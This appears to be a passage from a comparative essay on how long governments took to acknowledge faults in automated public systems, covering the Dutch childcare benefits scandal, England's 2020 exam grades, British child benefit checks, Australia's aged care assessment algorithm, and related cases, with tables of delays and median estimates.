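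In March 2020 Donner's final report identified 22 more investigations, with perhaps 3,000 affected parents, in which officials might have shown the same bias. It also described a much larger group of parents whom ordinary enforcement of the rules had driven into serious and sometimes lasting debt. The committee proposed revising repayment demands of €10,000 or more from the previous five years, with a hardship scheme for older ones. The cabinet lowered the threshold to €1,500 and dropped the time limit. It estimated that the whole operation would cost €500 million.

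Renske Leijten, a Socialist member of parliament who had campaigned for the parents, argued in the DutchNews interview that the government had been protecting itself. She pointed to repeated remarks in the official papers that the group must not become too big. There is a more innocent explanation in Rutte's briefing file, which is that the finance ministry did not grasp the scale until mid-2019. This is believable for the bias in CAF 11, but much less so for the all-or-nothing rule. Officials and state secretaries had been trying to soften that rule since 2012, and the fear of setting a precedent was in writing by the autumn of 2019.

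One good effect of the partial admission was that many parents who had never heard of Dadim recognised their own troubles in Donner's interim report and came forward. Their numbers then grew for six years. DutchNews' *Over 33,000 families acknowledged as benefit scandal victims* (2024) and Palmen's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen* (2026) document the later stages of that growth.

| Date | Who was counted | Number |
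|---|---|---|
| November 2019 | Parents in CAF 11 | About 300 |
| March 2020 | Parents in 22 similar investigations | Perhaps 3,000 |
| December 2020 | Families whose benefit the department had stopped since 2014 | 9,000 to 26,000 |
| January 2024 | Parents recognised as victims, out of 68,376 applicants | 33,335 |
| December 2025 | Parents recognised as victims, out of 69,577 applicants | 43,753 |

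The table shows how small a part of the problem the government had accepted in 2019. It does not track the growth of one population, because the first three rows are estimates of particular groups and the last two are results of individual assessments. Even the redress organisation missed many people at first. About 14,740 of the parents it had recognised by the end of 2025, roughly a third, had failed its initial check and were recognised only after a fuller assessment.

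In December 2020 a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which blamed the tax administration, the legislature and the courts. The cabinet resigned over it on 15 January 2021. A second parliamentary report, published in February 2024, concluded that all three branches of the state had been blind to people and to the law, and warned that the same patterns could cause another scandal at any moment.

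### A separate delay for each fault

| Fault | First complaint | Acknowledgement | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAF 11 | Autumn 2014 | June 2019 | About 4 years 9 months |
| All or nothing rule | 2010 at the latest | March 2020 | 9 to 10 years |
| Risk model and nationality | None with a date | 2020 | At most about 7 years |

June 2019 is a better date for the CAF 11 acknowledgement than November 2017, because that is when Snel stopped the collection and promised to repair the harm. The November 2017 letter conceded a lack of balance, but the state kept collecting from some of the families. The delay would be three years and two months if that letter counted as the acknowledgement, and a little over five years if the date were November 2019, when the whole cabinet accepted that there had been bias.

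If the February 2015 conclusion reached an official with the power to restore the benefits, detection took about five months and acceptance took more than four years. On a more cautious reading, detection came in March 2017, when the department's managers had both a court ruling and Palmen's memo, and acceptance took another two years and three months.

For the all or nothing rule, the government's response to Donner's final report is the first clear public admission that ordinary enforcement had done serious harm. Weekers tried to soften the rule in 2012, which shows that a member of the government knew of the problem by then, so acceptance took more than seven years. The delay is four months shorter if the legal changes announced in November 2019 are counted as the admission instead. For much of this period, the highest court held that the government was right.

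There was no first complaint about the risk model, because people did not know it had given them a score. In spring 2019 the privacy regulator began to investigate the use of second nationality, and Leijten asked in parliament about ethnic profiling. In 2020 the tax administration admitted that it had subjected 11,000 people to extra scrutiny because of their dual nationality. This was about a year after the questions started, but up to seven years after the model came into use. The admission covered checks based on nationality in general and did not explain how the model had scored anyone. In February 2020 the tax administration shut down the FSV, a separate list of suspected fraudsters. The people on it began to receive letters of apology in September 2022.

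### Redress since 2020

Palmen, whose memo the managers had set aside in 2017, is now the state secretary in charge of redress. A recognised parent gets back the money wrongly reclaimed, another 25 per cent of that amount for material damage, and €500 for each half-year between the first bad news and the final assessment, with a minimum total of €30,000. Each year of delay therefore costs the state €1,000 for every parent whose award is above the minimum. The average award is about €40,400. In answers published by the Eerste Kamer (2026), the Dutch senate, the government put the budget for the whole operation at €11.3 billion, more than twenty times the estimate of March 2020.

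Nearly all the assessments were complete by February 2026, though about 7,400 parents had objected to theirs, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026). Parents who lost a house, a job or their health can claim additional damages, but these claims have moved slowly. By March some 19,000 parents had applied and 3,300 had received money. Another 9,000 were waiting for a special committee that would have needed 15 years to reach them all, so the government asked them to choose a quicker route (Rijksoverheid, *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes*, 2026). One such route, a new online service called MijnHerstel, had about 2,300 users and 75 completed settlements by the middle of the year, according to Blik op Nieuws' *Vergoeden aanvullende schade gedupeerde ouders gaat sneller*.

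In September 2026 Palmen warned parliament that the government could miss its target of making every claimant an offer by the end of 2027. The foundation that four in five claimants prefer was handling about 300 cases a month and needed to handle at least 675, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*. The Ombudsman was also still receiving complaints. Welingelichte Kringen's *Ombudsman wil dat toeslagenouders beter geïnformeerd worden* describes a father who asked in 2021 for the file the state held on him. Officials promised it several times, but he never got it.

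## Systems whose faults were admitted or investigated within months

Some governments have backed down much faster than the Dutch government did. In 2020 ministers took four days to abandon England's exam grades and a week to abandon Scotland's. In 2025 the British tax authority apologised within weeks for wrongly stopping child benefit. In Australia, the Ombudsman began investigating complaints about the aged care assessment system less than six months after its algorithm became compulsory. The Australian government has promised changes but has not yet admitted a fault in the sense used for the other cases.

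| Event | England's exam grades | British child benefit | Australian aged care assessments |
|---|---|---|---|
| System in use | August 2020 | Pilot in 2024, nationwide from September 2025 | 1 November 2025 |
| First complaint | 13 August 2020 | October 2025 at the latest | 27 November 2025 at the latest |
| Internal knowledge | July 2020 at the latest | October 2025 at the latest | None with a firm date |
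| First outside finding | August 2020 (press) | October 2025 (press) | 26 October 2026 (Ombudsman) |
| Practice stopped | 17 August 2020 | Autumn 2025 | Still in use |
| Acknowledgement | 17 August 2020 | Early November 2025 at the latest | None by the end of November 2026 |
| Redress | August 2020 | From late 2025 | No general arrangement |

### The exam grades of August 2020

British schools closed in March 2020 because of the pandemic, and the government cancelled that summer's exams. Pupils still needed grades, especially the eighteen-year-olds whose university places depended on their A-level results. Ofqual, the exams regulator for England, asked teachers to estimate the grade each pupil would have got and to rank the pupils in each subject. It trusted the rankings more than the grades, because teachers tend to grade generously, some more than others.

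For a class of more than about fifteen, Ofqual's model ignored the teachers' grades. It started from the school's results in the subject over the previous three years and adjusted them for how well the new class had done in earlier exams. Put simply, the share of the class that would receive a given grade was

share = C + r × (q − p).

Here C is the share of the school's earlier pupils who got that grade, q is the share the model predicted for the 2020 class from that class's earlier exam results, and p is the share it predicted for the previous classes from theirs. The last term, r, is the proportion of pupils with such results on record.

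For example, a physics class might have 20 pupils, in a school where 5 per cent of earlier pupils got the top grade. If q is 15 per cent, p is 10 per cent and r is 1, the share comes to 10 per cent, so the top grade goes to the first two pupils in the teacher's ranking, however sure the teacher was that the third deserved it too. If nobody at the school had got the top grade in three years, and the new class resembled the old ones, even the best pupil could not get it.

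Students in very small classes kept the grades their teachers gave them, and those in classes of between about five and fifteen got a mixture of their teachers' grades and the algorithm's. This favoured private schools, which teach more subjects in small groups. The proportion of A and A* grades rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 2 points at comprehensives.

When the results came out on 13 August, the model had lowered 39.1 per cent of the teachers' A-level grades. Most fell by one grade, and about 3.5 per cent fell by two or more. In July the House of Commons Education Committee had questioned whether the process would be fair, and Sir Jon Coles, a former senior education official, had told the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, that the model would be at best 75 per cent accurate. On this evidence the detection delay was zero, because a minister knew of the problem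 before any pupil could complain.

Ministers in London had also just seen the same thing happen in Scotland. The Scottish exams authority published its results on 4 August, after lowering about 124,000 of the teachers' estimates. It had cut the estimated pass rate for Highers, the exams Scottish pupils need for university, by 15.2 percentage points in the poorest areas and 6.9 in the richest. First Minister Nicola Sturgeon apologised on 10 August, and the next day her government restored the teachers' grades.

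In England, Williamson first offered a smaller concession, promising on 11 August that pupils could appeal on the strength of their mock exams. Ofqual published rules for these appeals on 15 August and withdrew them the same evening. Two days later Williamson announced that pupils would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's. He said that the process had produced more inconsistencies than appeals could resolve, and Ofqual's chairman, Roger Taylor, apologised. That was an admission about the system, so the acknowledgement delay was four days. Taylor later told MPs that the basic mistake had been to believe the public would ever accept such a method. The program had largely stopped grades from rising, as ministers wanted.

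The government admitted the fault quickly for several reasons. Hundreds of thousands of pupils received their grades on the same morning, with television crews in the school halls. A pupil could see how the model had affected her by comparing its grade with her teacher's, without understanding the formula. Universities were filling their places that week, and sixteen-year-olds were due to get their grades on 20 August. Ofqual also already held every teacher's grade and could use those instead.

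Dropping the algorithm's A-level grades in 2020 cost the government little money, and ministers had no debts to refund or convictions to reopen. But it caused other problems. The share of entries graded A or A* rose from about a quarter in 2019 to nearly two-fifths, and universities had to find room for students they had turned down.

### Child benefit and the missing return flights

His Majesty's Revenue and Customs (HMRC), the British tax authority, pays parents child benefit, which in 2025 was £26.05 a week for a first child and £17.25 for each further one. Parents normally lose it if they leave the country for more than eight weeks. In 2024 HMRC compared its claims with the Home Office's records of international travel to find parents who had emigrated without saying so. Fifteen investigators stopped about 2,600 claims. In August 2025 HMRC announced that a much larger team would extend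 the checks to the whole country, and it expected to save £350 million over five years.

The travel records showed departures more reliably than returns. A family could fly out of Belfast, return through Dublin and drive home across a border without passport checks. Other parents had booked a flight and never boarded it. HMRC took a missing return journey as a sign of emigration and stopped the payments before the parents could reply to its letter. Michigan's fraud program had, with as little justification, treated unanswered questionnaires as a sign of fraud.

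Parents in Northern Ireland were among the first to complain publicly, in October 2025. Journalists at the Guardian and The Detail, a Belfast news site, showed that many of these cases had the same cause. HMRC had opened inquiries into about 23,500 families. Some really had moved abroad, but a large share, probably more than half, had been entitled to the money all along.

By early November HMRC had apologised and promised to repay families whose benefit it had wrongly stopped. It would give parents a month to respond before suspending a payment, and would also check payroll records, which show whether a parent still works in Britain. Meg Hillier, who chairs the House of Commons Treasury Committee, demanded an explanation.

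The delay was about two months at most if counted from the nationwide checks in September. It could be longer, because the 2024 pilot also counts as use and a family in it may have complained about the same mistake.

Parents could easily show that HMRC was wrong. Someone with a recent payslip and a child at the local school had plainly not emigrated, and an official could see this without studying the law or inspecting software. HMRC also owed most families only a few weeks' payments, and it could apologise and continue its programme with better checks. The Post Office, by contrast, could hardly have apologised for Horizon's figures and kept using them to prosecute people.

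### An aged care algorithm that assessors cannot overrule

Since 1 November 2025, older Australians have had to be assessed with the Integrated Assessment Tool to get publicly funded home care under the Support at Home programme. A trained assessor visits or telephones, asks about health, mobility and circumstances, and enters the answers. One algorithm then assigns a funding level and another a priority in the queue. Hindustan Times' *Australia's aged care algorithm is under fire. At last, someone's listening* lists eight levels, worth from $10,731 to $78,106 a year, and estimates that an error of one level makes a difference of $5,300 to $20,000. The health department describes the algorithm as a set of rules and says it is not artificial intelligence, according to Healthed's *First Robodebt, now NDIS & aged care*.

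A second official, the assessment delegate, signs off the result but may not change the level. Early guidance had told assessors they could override the algorithm. HelloCare (2025), a news site for the sector, reported on 27 November that new manuals had withdrawn that power by the launch, except in limited situations such as end-of-life care. In the same article, experienced assessors complained that they spent hours gathering details about a person and had in effect become data-entry clerks. This is the earliest firmly dated complaint about the missing override.

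The government removed assessors' power to override the algorithm because, under the previous scheme, people with similar needs received very different amounts depending on where they lived and who assessed them. Senator Nita Green, speaking for the government in OpenAustralia's *Aged Care Amendment (Restoring Human Override for Aged Care Needs Assessments) Bill* (2026), said that 20 to 25 per cent of packages nationally were at the highest of the old levels in 2024–25, but as many as 60 per cent were in some jurisdictions. About $4 billion was unspent in people's accounts. She argued that the old unfairness would return if assessors could set the algorithm aside whenever they liked.

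Penny Allman-Payne, a Greens senator, replied that a place with more high-level packages may have more people with complex needs. Green's figures can't settle the disagreement because they don't include how sick people were in each place or how two assessors rated the same person.

They also do not show that the algorithm is accurate. The best test would be to record what care people at different levels of need receive and how well they do on it. The Hindustan Times article finds no public evidence that anyone did this. Instead, experts used the assessment answers to estimate how much support a person would need. The Nightly's *Health officials reveal no audit on algorithm which assesses older Aussies* reports from a Senate hearing that an outside organisation had checked the data used to build the algorithm, but that no independent clinicians had checked its results.

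The department pointed to 22,000 live trials of the assessment questions in 2023 and to more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman later replied that the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation, according to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026).

### From complaints to a promised referral route

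The complaints quickly reached parliament, where on 9 February 2026 Monique Ryan, an independent member, asked the aged care minister, Sam Rae, whether his reforms were "robo aged care". Rae said that the algorithm did not replace assessors but relied on what they had recorded (Egan, 2026, *Aged Care Minister responds to concerns over Integrated Assessment Tool algorithm*). This was true, but it did not answer the complaint, since an assessor can record everything correctly and still get a result she thinks is wrong.

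On 20 February a group of members outside the main parties wrote to Rae that many constituents were having trouble with the new assessment system. Their letter, *Implementation of Aged Care Reforms* (2026), asked him for an urgent update. Officials in his department also settled "dot points on override" in an email marked highly important, which appears in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Documents related to the Integrated Assessment Tool* (2026). They wrote that delegates had to follow the method prescribed in the rules when deciding a funding level. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, an official told senators much the same, and Senator David Pocock asked what the delegate was for in that case.

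In March Rae said in a radio interview covered by HelloCare (2026) that the tool was "doing a good job". His main evidence was how few people asked for a review. He later said in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026) that there had been 260,000 assessments between September and March, and that half a per cent of the people assessed had sought a review.

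That rate is weak evidence. The period it covers begins two months before the tool became mandatory. People often don't know how their answers led to their level, and a review can take 90 days, which is a long time for someone who is frail. Michigan's unemployment agency also had few appeals, yet its staff later reversed about 70 per cent of the findings that nobody had appealed.

Some 800 people had asked for a review by about April, according to the Hindustan Times article. Liao, in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*, puts the total at 989 since November, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June the department had finished 606 of the 989.

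| Outcome of review | Number |
|---|---|
| Decision upheld | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
| Request had no legal standing | 102 |
| Outcome not given | 65 |

The department changed 132 (59 per cent) of the 224 decisions that it is known to have either upheld or changed on review. People with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review, so the error rate among all assessments is probably much lower. Some of the changes corrected what an assessor had entered, so they are not evidence of a fault in the algorithm. Even so, having to change more than half of these decisions gave the department reason to check a random sample of the others.

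The Commonwealth Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, confirmed in mid-April that his office was investigating automated aged care assessments. Commissioners at the Australian Human Rights Commission welcomed the decision in *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026). Critics objected that he was examining complaints about the assessments and not the algorithm itself, according to HelloCare's *Ombudsman investigating complaints about aged care tool* (2026).

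Meanwhile the government made narrower changes. On 3 June it announced a faster route for people with motor neurone disease, whose condition can worsen within weeks and whose urgency the tool had repeatedly missed. It also began a rapid review of how the system set priorities, but The Weekly SOURCE (2026) confirmed that the review excluded human oversight. Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, then introduced a bill to let assessors override the algorithm and to let anyone assessed since November 2025 ask for a fresh assessment if they believed the result was wrong.

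On the morning of 2 July, with the Senate about to vote, Rae promised on the radio a new way to change assessment results. If a delegate thought that the assessment was accurate but the resulting level didn't meet the person's needs, the assessment organisation could refer the case to the head of the department, who could change the result. He called this a "refinement" for a small number of people. Egan (2026) reported in *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* that Ruston's bill passed the Senate that day, with only Labor, the governing party, voting against it. The bill still had to pass the House of Representatives, where Labor has a majority.

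Rae had said that the bill would cost between $6 billion and $11 billion and lengthen waits by about five months. Egan calls these figures unsubstantiated. They are also hard to reconcile with Rae's claim that the tool fails only a few people, since overrides would cost billions only if assessors raised many classifications. Allman-Payne took the cost warning as a sign that the government had designed the tool to save money. The government could answer that unrestrained assessors would award too much, as it believes some did before. Without an independent check of the results, neither side can show how much of the extra money would go to people who need it.

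### What the Ombudsman found, and what ministers conceded

Anderson reported on 26 October 2026 that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He thought a reasonable person would lack confidence that the system was fair and consistent, and that the department might still not understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. UA.News reported that the department had also failed to ensure that assessment providers met the quality controls in their contracts, or that all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

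Socialmag's *Aide à domicile* (2026) reports that one family told Anderson's office their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. It also reports that Anderson criticised the department for not making enough use of complaints to find faults.

Anderson's ten recommendations included a law to let delegates substitute their own decision when a result was clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests. The department "noted" this recommendation and pointed to its referral route, which is due to start in January 2027. The department had published information about the funding algorithm on 6 October, but Anderson said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce the results.

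Rae and the health minister, Mark Butler, responded that they had "heard that the assessment system isn't always getting it right" and had listened and acted. This is the closest the government has come to an acknowledgement. A lenient reader could count it as one, because it concerns the system rather than one person's assessment, and would then put the delay at eleven months.

This still falls short of an admission that the system is wronging people. Any system that assesses hundreds of thousands of people gets some assessments wrong, and the ministers did not say that the algorithm sets levels too low or that removing the override was a mistake. In late November a Senate committee asked for an override in law, and Rae again defended the government's approach, according to HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms*.

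By the end of November 2026, a year had passed since the assessors' complaints in HelloCare. A stricter count starts with the constituents' complaints in the letter of 20 February, because assessors are not the people who lose care, and gives a delay of nine months. Both figures are minimums because the case is still open.

How much of this time went to detection depends on the fault. The department removed the override itself, so detecting that fault took no time. Nobody yet knows whether the algorithm underestimates people's needs, because Anderson's investigators did not test its clinical results. Detection of that possible fault will not be complete until someone has good evidence. An independent review of how the system sets levels and priorities is due to report in the first half of 2027.

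Public sympathy alone doesn't explain the difference in speed, because Australia's older people have as much of it as England's pupils had. The older people get their results one household at a time, and no official list shows what a human would have decided. Some of those affected will also die before a correction. HeadTopics cites figures from earlier in 2026 showing that more than 6,400 people had died while waiting for their funding, although the queue has causes besides the algorithm.

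An override would need little new administration, because trained assessors already interview the people concerned. ANAO's *Aged care single assessment system* describes the contracts they work under, which are worth $1.5 billion over five years. The expense would come from the extra care the assessors might award each year.

The memory of Robodebt seems to have sped up the scrutiny. Ryan took her phrase from it in February, and Anderson had a set of recommendations from it to measure the department against. It may also have made ministers more careful with their words, since a plain admission would have invited comparison with Robodebt, which they were trying to avoid.

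## The delays compared

The Australian aged care case was still open at the end of November 2026, so its delay can only be given as a minimum. The same is true of other cases, including one of the three not yet compared: a Canadian payroll system, the Arkansas algorithm for home care hours, and a Dutch risk score for students.

### Phoenix, Arkansas and DUO

In February 2016 the Canadian government launched Phoenix, a system that pays most federal employees. It underpaid some of them, overpaid others and left some with nothing. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada found in *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* that the executives in charge had launched it knowing it had significant problems, and that no independent body was overseeing them. According to committee evidence on openparliament.ca, they did not mention these problems when they told the department's most senior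 official that Phoenix was ready.

The department then took four months to recognise that its employees had serious pay problems, as the auditors reported in *Phoenix Pay Problems*. It cannot have publicly admitted the problems any sooner. The repair has taken far longer. In September 2025 more than 233,000 pay transactions, affecting over 133,000 people, were still outstanding, according to *Opportunity to address risks before launching the government’s new pay system* (2026). Lethbridge News Now reports that the government expects to have every department on a replacement by March 2031, fifteen years after the launch. Michigan, by contrast, switched off its automatic fraud findings well before it apologised for them.

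In Arkansas, one person whose home care hours the algorithm had cut wrote to ask the state to turn it off and return to human assessors. Nobody in the state could explain the cut. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) reports that Arkansas abandoned the algorithm three years later, after a state court invalidated it. In 2023 the state agreed to pay $460,000 to three plaintiffs, while hundreds of people with similar cuts received nothing. Neither that paper nor the account by Pi and colleagues reports the agency admitting that the algorithm was wrong.

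DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, used a risk score to choose which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. In June 2023 journalists reported that nearly all the accused students they had traced had a migration background. About eight months later, on 1 March 2024, the education minister apologised for indirect discrimination. But the agency had been scoring students since 2012, and students who did not know about the score could not complain about it. As with the risk model for childcare benefits, there is no dated first complaint from which to measure the delay.

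### The table

| Case | Count starts | To first outside finding | To end of the practice | To acknowledgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | December 2000 | 8 years 5 months (press) | Nearly 13 years (prosecutions only) | 19 years |
| Dutch all-or-nothing rule | 2010 at the latest | Within a year (press) | About 9 years | 9 to 10 years |
| Dutch CAF 11 investigation | Autumn 2014 | About 2 years 6 months (court) | About 2 years | About 4 years 9 months |
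| Robodebt | December 2016 | Under 1 month (press) | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 11 months |
| MiDAS | April 2014 | None (the same ruling) | 1 year 3 months | 2 years 9 months |
| Phoenix | February 2016 | At most about 1 year 9 months (auditor) | Over 10 years, still in use | 4 months at the earliest |
| British child benefit | September 2025 | Under 2 months (press) | About 2 months | About 2 months at most |
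| England's exam grades | 13 August 2020 | Within 4 days (press) | 4 days | 4 days |
| Australian aged care | 27 November 2025 | 11 months (ombudsman) | Over 12 months, still in use | Over 12 months, none yet |
| Arkansas home care | No exact date | Within about 3 years (court) | About 3 years | None on record |
| DUO student checks | No dated complaint | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; 8 months after the press reports |

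A press report counts as an outside finding here if it describes several unconnected people with the same problem. The delay for Phoenix runs from the system's launch, and the delay for child benefit runs from the start of the nationwide checks, because the first complaint in each case has no firm date. Robodebt's delay runs from the public outcry, which gives the shortest of its possible delays.

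An early outside finding was evidently not enough to bring an early admission. In each of the four long cases (Horizon, Robodebt, MiDAS and CAF 11), an outsider had identified the problem at least two years and three months before the government admitted it. The gap was more than ten years for Horizon. For Robodebt it was two years and eight months counting from Terry Carney's tribunal ruling, and longer counting from the newspaper reports of December 2016.

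### Medians under different definitions

The four long cases took 2 years 9 months, 2 years 11 months, 4 years 9 months and 19 years. Their median acknowledgement delay, halfway between the two middle values, is 3 years 10 months. Their average is more than seven years, almost entirely because of Horizon.

A stricter or looser idea of what counts as an admission moves the median less than one might expect.

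| What counts as the admission | Horizon | Robodebt | MiDAS | CAF 11 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First partial concession | 19 years | 2 years 11 months | 1 year 9 months | 3 years 2 months | About 3 years |
| Error admitted (as in the table above) | 19 years | 2 years 11 months | 2 years 9 months | 4 years 9 months | 3 years 10 months |
| Fuller apology or acceptance | 20 years 4 months | 3 years 6 months | 2 years 9 months | A little over 5 years | About 4 years 3 months |

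Under the loose definition, Michigan's general agreement with its auditors in February 2016 and the Dutch tax chief's letter of November 2017 about a lost balance both count as admissions. Under the strict definition, the admissions are the Post Office's apology of April 2021, the Australian prime minister's apology of June 2020 and the Dutch cabinet's acceptance of institutional bias. The choice of fault affects the delays more than the choice of definition does. If the all-or-nothing rule represents the Dutch case instead of CAF 11, the median delay for the four cases rises to between six and six and a half years.

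Adding Phoenix, child benefit, the exam grades, aged care and Arkansas makes nine cases. The median delay is 2 years 9 months if aged care and Arkansas are counted at their minimum waits so far, and 2 years 11 months if neither government ever admits a fault. The first figure falls to 1 year 9 months under the loose definition and doesn't change under the strict one.

That figure is less stable than it looks, because few of the delays lie near the middle. The nine cases exclude Scotland's exam grades, for which the first minister apologised after six days, because they nearly duplicate England's. Counting them as a separate case would lower the median by almost a year, to less than two years.

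### What so few cases can show

Suppose for a moment that someone had drawn the four long cases at random from all the faults that governments eventually admit. Each would have an even chance of falling above or below the true median, so the chance that all four fell on the same side would be

2 × (1/2)⁴ = 1/8.

If the four cases were a random sample, the true median would lie between the shortest and longest delays with a probability of seven in eight. But that range, from 2 years 9 months to 19 years, is too wide to be of much use, and the cases were not chosen at random. They are famous partly because they went on for so long, whereas an error that an agency corrects within weeks does not lead to a royal commission.

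Suppose that, of ten faulty programs, agencies repair six within a month and tell hardly anyone, admit the faults in three after three years, and never admit the fault in the last. A historian who works from inquiries and newspapers would find only the three and report a typical delay of three years, although the median for all ten is under a month. The real proportions are unknown, and I doubt anyone could reconstruct them from public records.

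A list of admissions leaves out faults that no government has admitted, however long their victims have been complaining, and this makes delays look shorter. Treating the wait so far in an open case as final has a similar effect. The median above counts aged care as twelve months, but the final delay could be two years or ten.

The four long cases therefore support only the claim that delays of several years have happened in four countries with working courts, a free press, an elected legislature and an official whose job was to receive complaints. They don't establish that governments in general take about four years to admit a fault.

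### What larger collections add

Four larger studies might seem to offer a way round the small numbers, but none of them measures the time from complaint to admission.

Johnson and colleagues studied 40 campaigns against algorithms in companies and governments. At the time of writing, the owners had abandoned 24 of the systems. The researchers built a timeline for each case and compared the systems that were abandoned quickly with those that were abandoned slowly. Most owners who gave up a system did so by choice. When a court or regulator had to force them, the process took much longer, often several years. In Idaho, lawyers for people with disabilities worked 2,000 hours and spent more than $40,000 on experts.

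But an owner can abandon a system without admitting that it was at fault. Johnson and colleagues found that relatively few owners explained publicly why they had dropped a system, and that most did not review the decisions it had already made. This is some evidence that unadmitted faults are common and that a comparison limited to admissions misses many of them.

Secrecy also delayed the start of many disputes. Pittsburgh began a trial of predictive policing in February 2017, and the public learned of it in October 2018, when researchers published a paper. The city said in June 2020 that the trial had ended. Almost half of the time between the launch and that announcement passed before anyone outside could object. Measuring the delay from the first complaint leaves out this period of secrecy, as it does for the DUO score.

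Pi and colleagues sorted institutions' responses to challenges into six groups: denying responsibility, denying or playing down the harm, restricting who may complain, defending the algorithm, keeping it secret, and making small concessions and delaying. The long cases include nearly all of these. Post Office helpline staff told callers that nobody else had the problem, Australian ministers defended averaging as normal practice, and the Michigan governor's office cited a one-year limit on reopening cases.

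Pi and colleagues found four disputes that ended within a year. In each, the harm was immediate, its source was obvious and the institution had an easy alternative. The dispute over England's exam grades fits this description well, since Ofqual already held the teachers' estimates. But the other three concerned two chatbots and the order in which Stanford's staff received Covid vaccines, so they are weak evidence about governments. An easy alternative also doesn't guarantee a quick end. Australian officials had checked incomes by hand before Robodebt, and could have gone back to doing so in January 2017.

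Pi and colleagues took many of their candidate cases from Johnson and colleagues, so where the two studies agree, they are partly describing the same events.

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes over algorithms, 30 of them classed as government benefits. Challengers had won 21 of those 30, lost two and were still waiting on seven, a success rate of 91 per cent among the finished cases. That rate doesn't apply to everyone wronged by a government program, because the collection includes only disputes that reached a court, a regulator or a formal complaint. Success can also mean a settlement of $50,000 without any admission. Horizon and MiDAS each appear twice, and one of the 30 cases is an audit of New York's law on hiring software. Stewart gives the year of each outcome but not of the first complaint, so delays can't be calculated from the collection.

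It does contain an indirect clue. Of the 28 disputes where the challengers had no access to evidence about the system, 17 were still open, compared with 31 of the 140 where they had some. Stewart suggests that arguments over evidence may slow cases down. That is plausible given Horizon, where Fujitsu kept the error logs, but challengers in a recent lawsuit may also lack evidence because the case has not yet reached the stage at which the other side must hand it over. One person coded all the cases, and Stewart says the figures do not establish causes.

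Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022), in *Automating Public Services*, studied only public systems that governments had cancelled or paused. They identified 61 in Australia, Canada, Europe, New Zealand and the United States, according to their publisher, Carnegie UK Trust (2022). In an early account of the project in The MJ, a British magazine for local government, they reported that the reasons for cancellation varied and overlapped, and that some agencies had found their systems less useful than expected. Governments evidently give up automated systems quite often, but an agency that drops a disappointing one has not necessarily conceded that it wronged anyone. The study also excludes, by design, systems that wronged people and stayed in use.

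### Detection, acceptance and the event that ended the wait

For several cases the evidence leaves open when detection ended and acceptance began, so the table gives a range.

| Case | Detection delay | Acceptance delay | What ended the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | 0 to 12 years 7 months | 6 years 5 months to 19 years | Settlement of the group action, five days before the judgment on the software |
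| All-or-nothing rule | About 2 years | More than 7 years | The highest court's change of mind, then Donner's final report |
| CAF 11 | 5 months to 2 years 6 months | 2 years 3 months to 4 years 4 months | Officials met parents and reread the original files |
| Robodebt | 0 to 1 month | 2 years 10 months to 2 years 11 months | Deanna Amato's test case |
| MiDAS | At most 1 year 3 months | At least about 1 year 6 months | The state's review of its own fraud findings |
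| Phoenix | 0 to 4 months | Unclear | Probably the visible failure to pay staff |
| Child benefit | Under 2 months | Weeks | Press reports that connected the families |
| Exam grades | 0 | 4 days | Protests, with more results due three days later |
| Aged care | 0 for the missing override | Over 12 months | Still open |
| Arkansas | Unknown | Still open | A court ended the practice, without an admission |

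In the four long cases, acceptance took a median of about two and a half years, even on the dates most favourable to the governments. Acceptance made up at least about a third of the delay in Horizon, roughly half in CAF 11 and MiDAS, and nearly all of it in Robodebt. These figures are minimums, because someone may have known earlier than the surviving papers prove. The detection delay in Phoenix was zero if the executives who launched it count as able to act, and four months if only their superior does.

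None of the four long delays ended because an ordinary complaint persuaded the agency. The Post Office and the Australian government gave way when a judge was about to rule. In Michigan and in the CAF 11 case, officials reviewed files they had held all along and found that the accusations were much weaker than they had believed. They did so only after outside pressure, from a federal lawsuit and a member of Congress in Michigan and from journalists and members of parliament in the Netherlands.

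### Testing the proposed causes

These cases suggest seven reasons for a long delay. A good explanation should apply to the slow cases and not to the fast ones, but most of the seven fail that test for at least one case.

In all four long cases, the agency expected citizens to prove the computer wrong. Subpostmasters had to explain a shortfall without seeing Fujitsu's records, Australians had to find payslips from years before, Dutch parents had to document every euro, and Michigan treated a failure to reply as an admission. HMRC also stopped child benefit before parents could reply, but it apologised within weeks. Those parents could prove their case with a recent payslip or a letter from a school. The length of the delay seems to depend more on how hard the proof is to get, and who holds it, than on who has to provide it.

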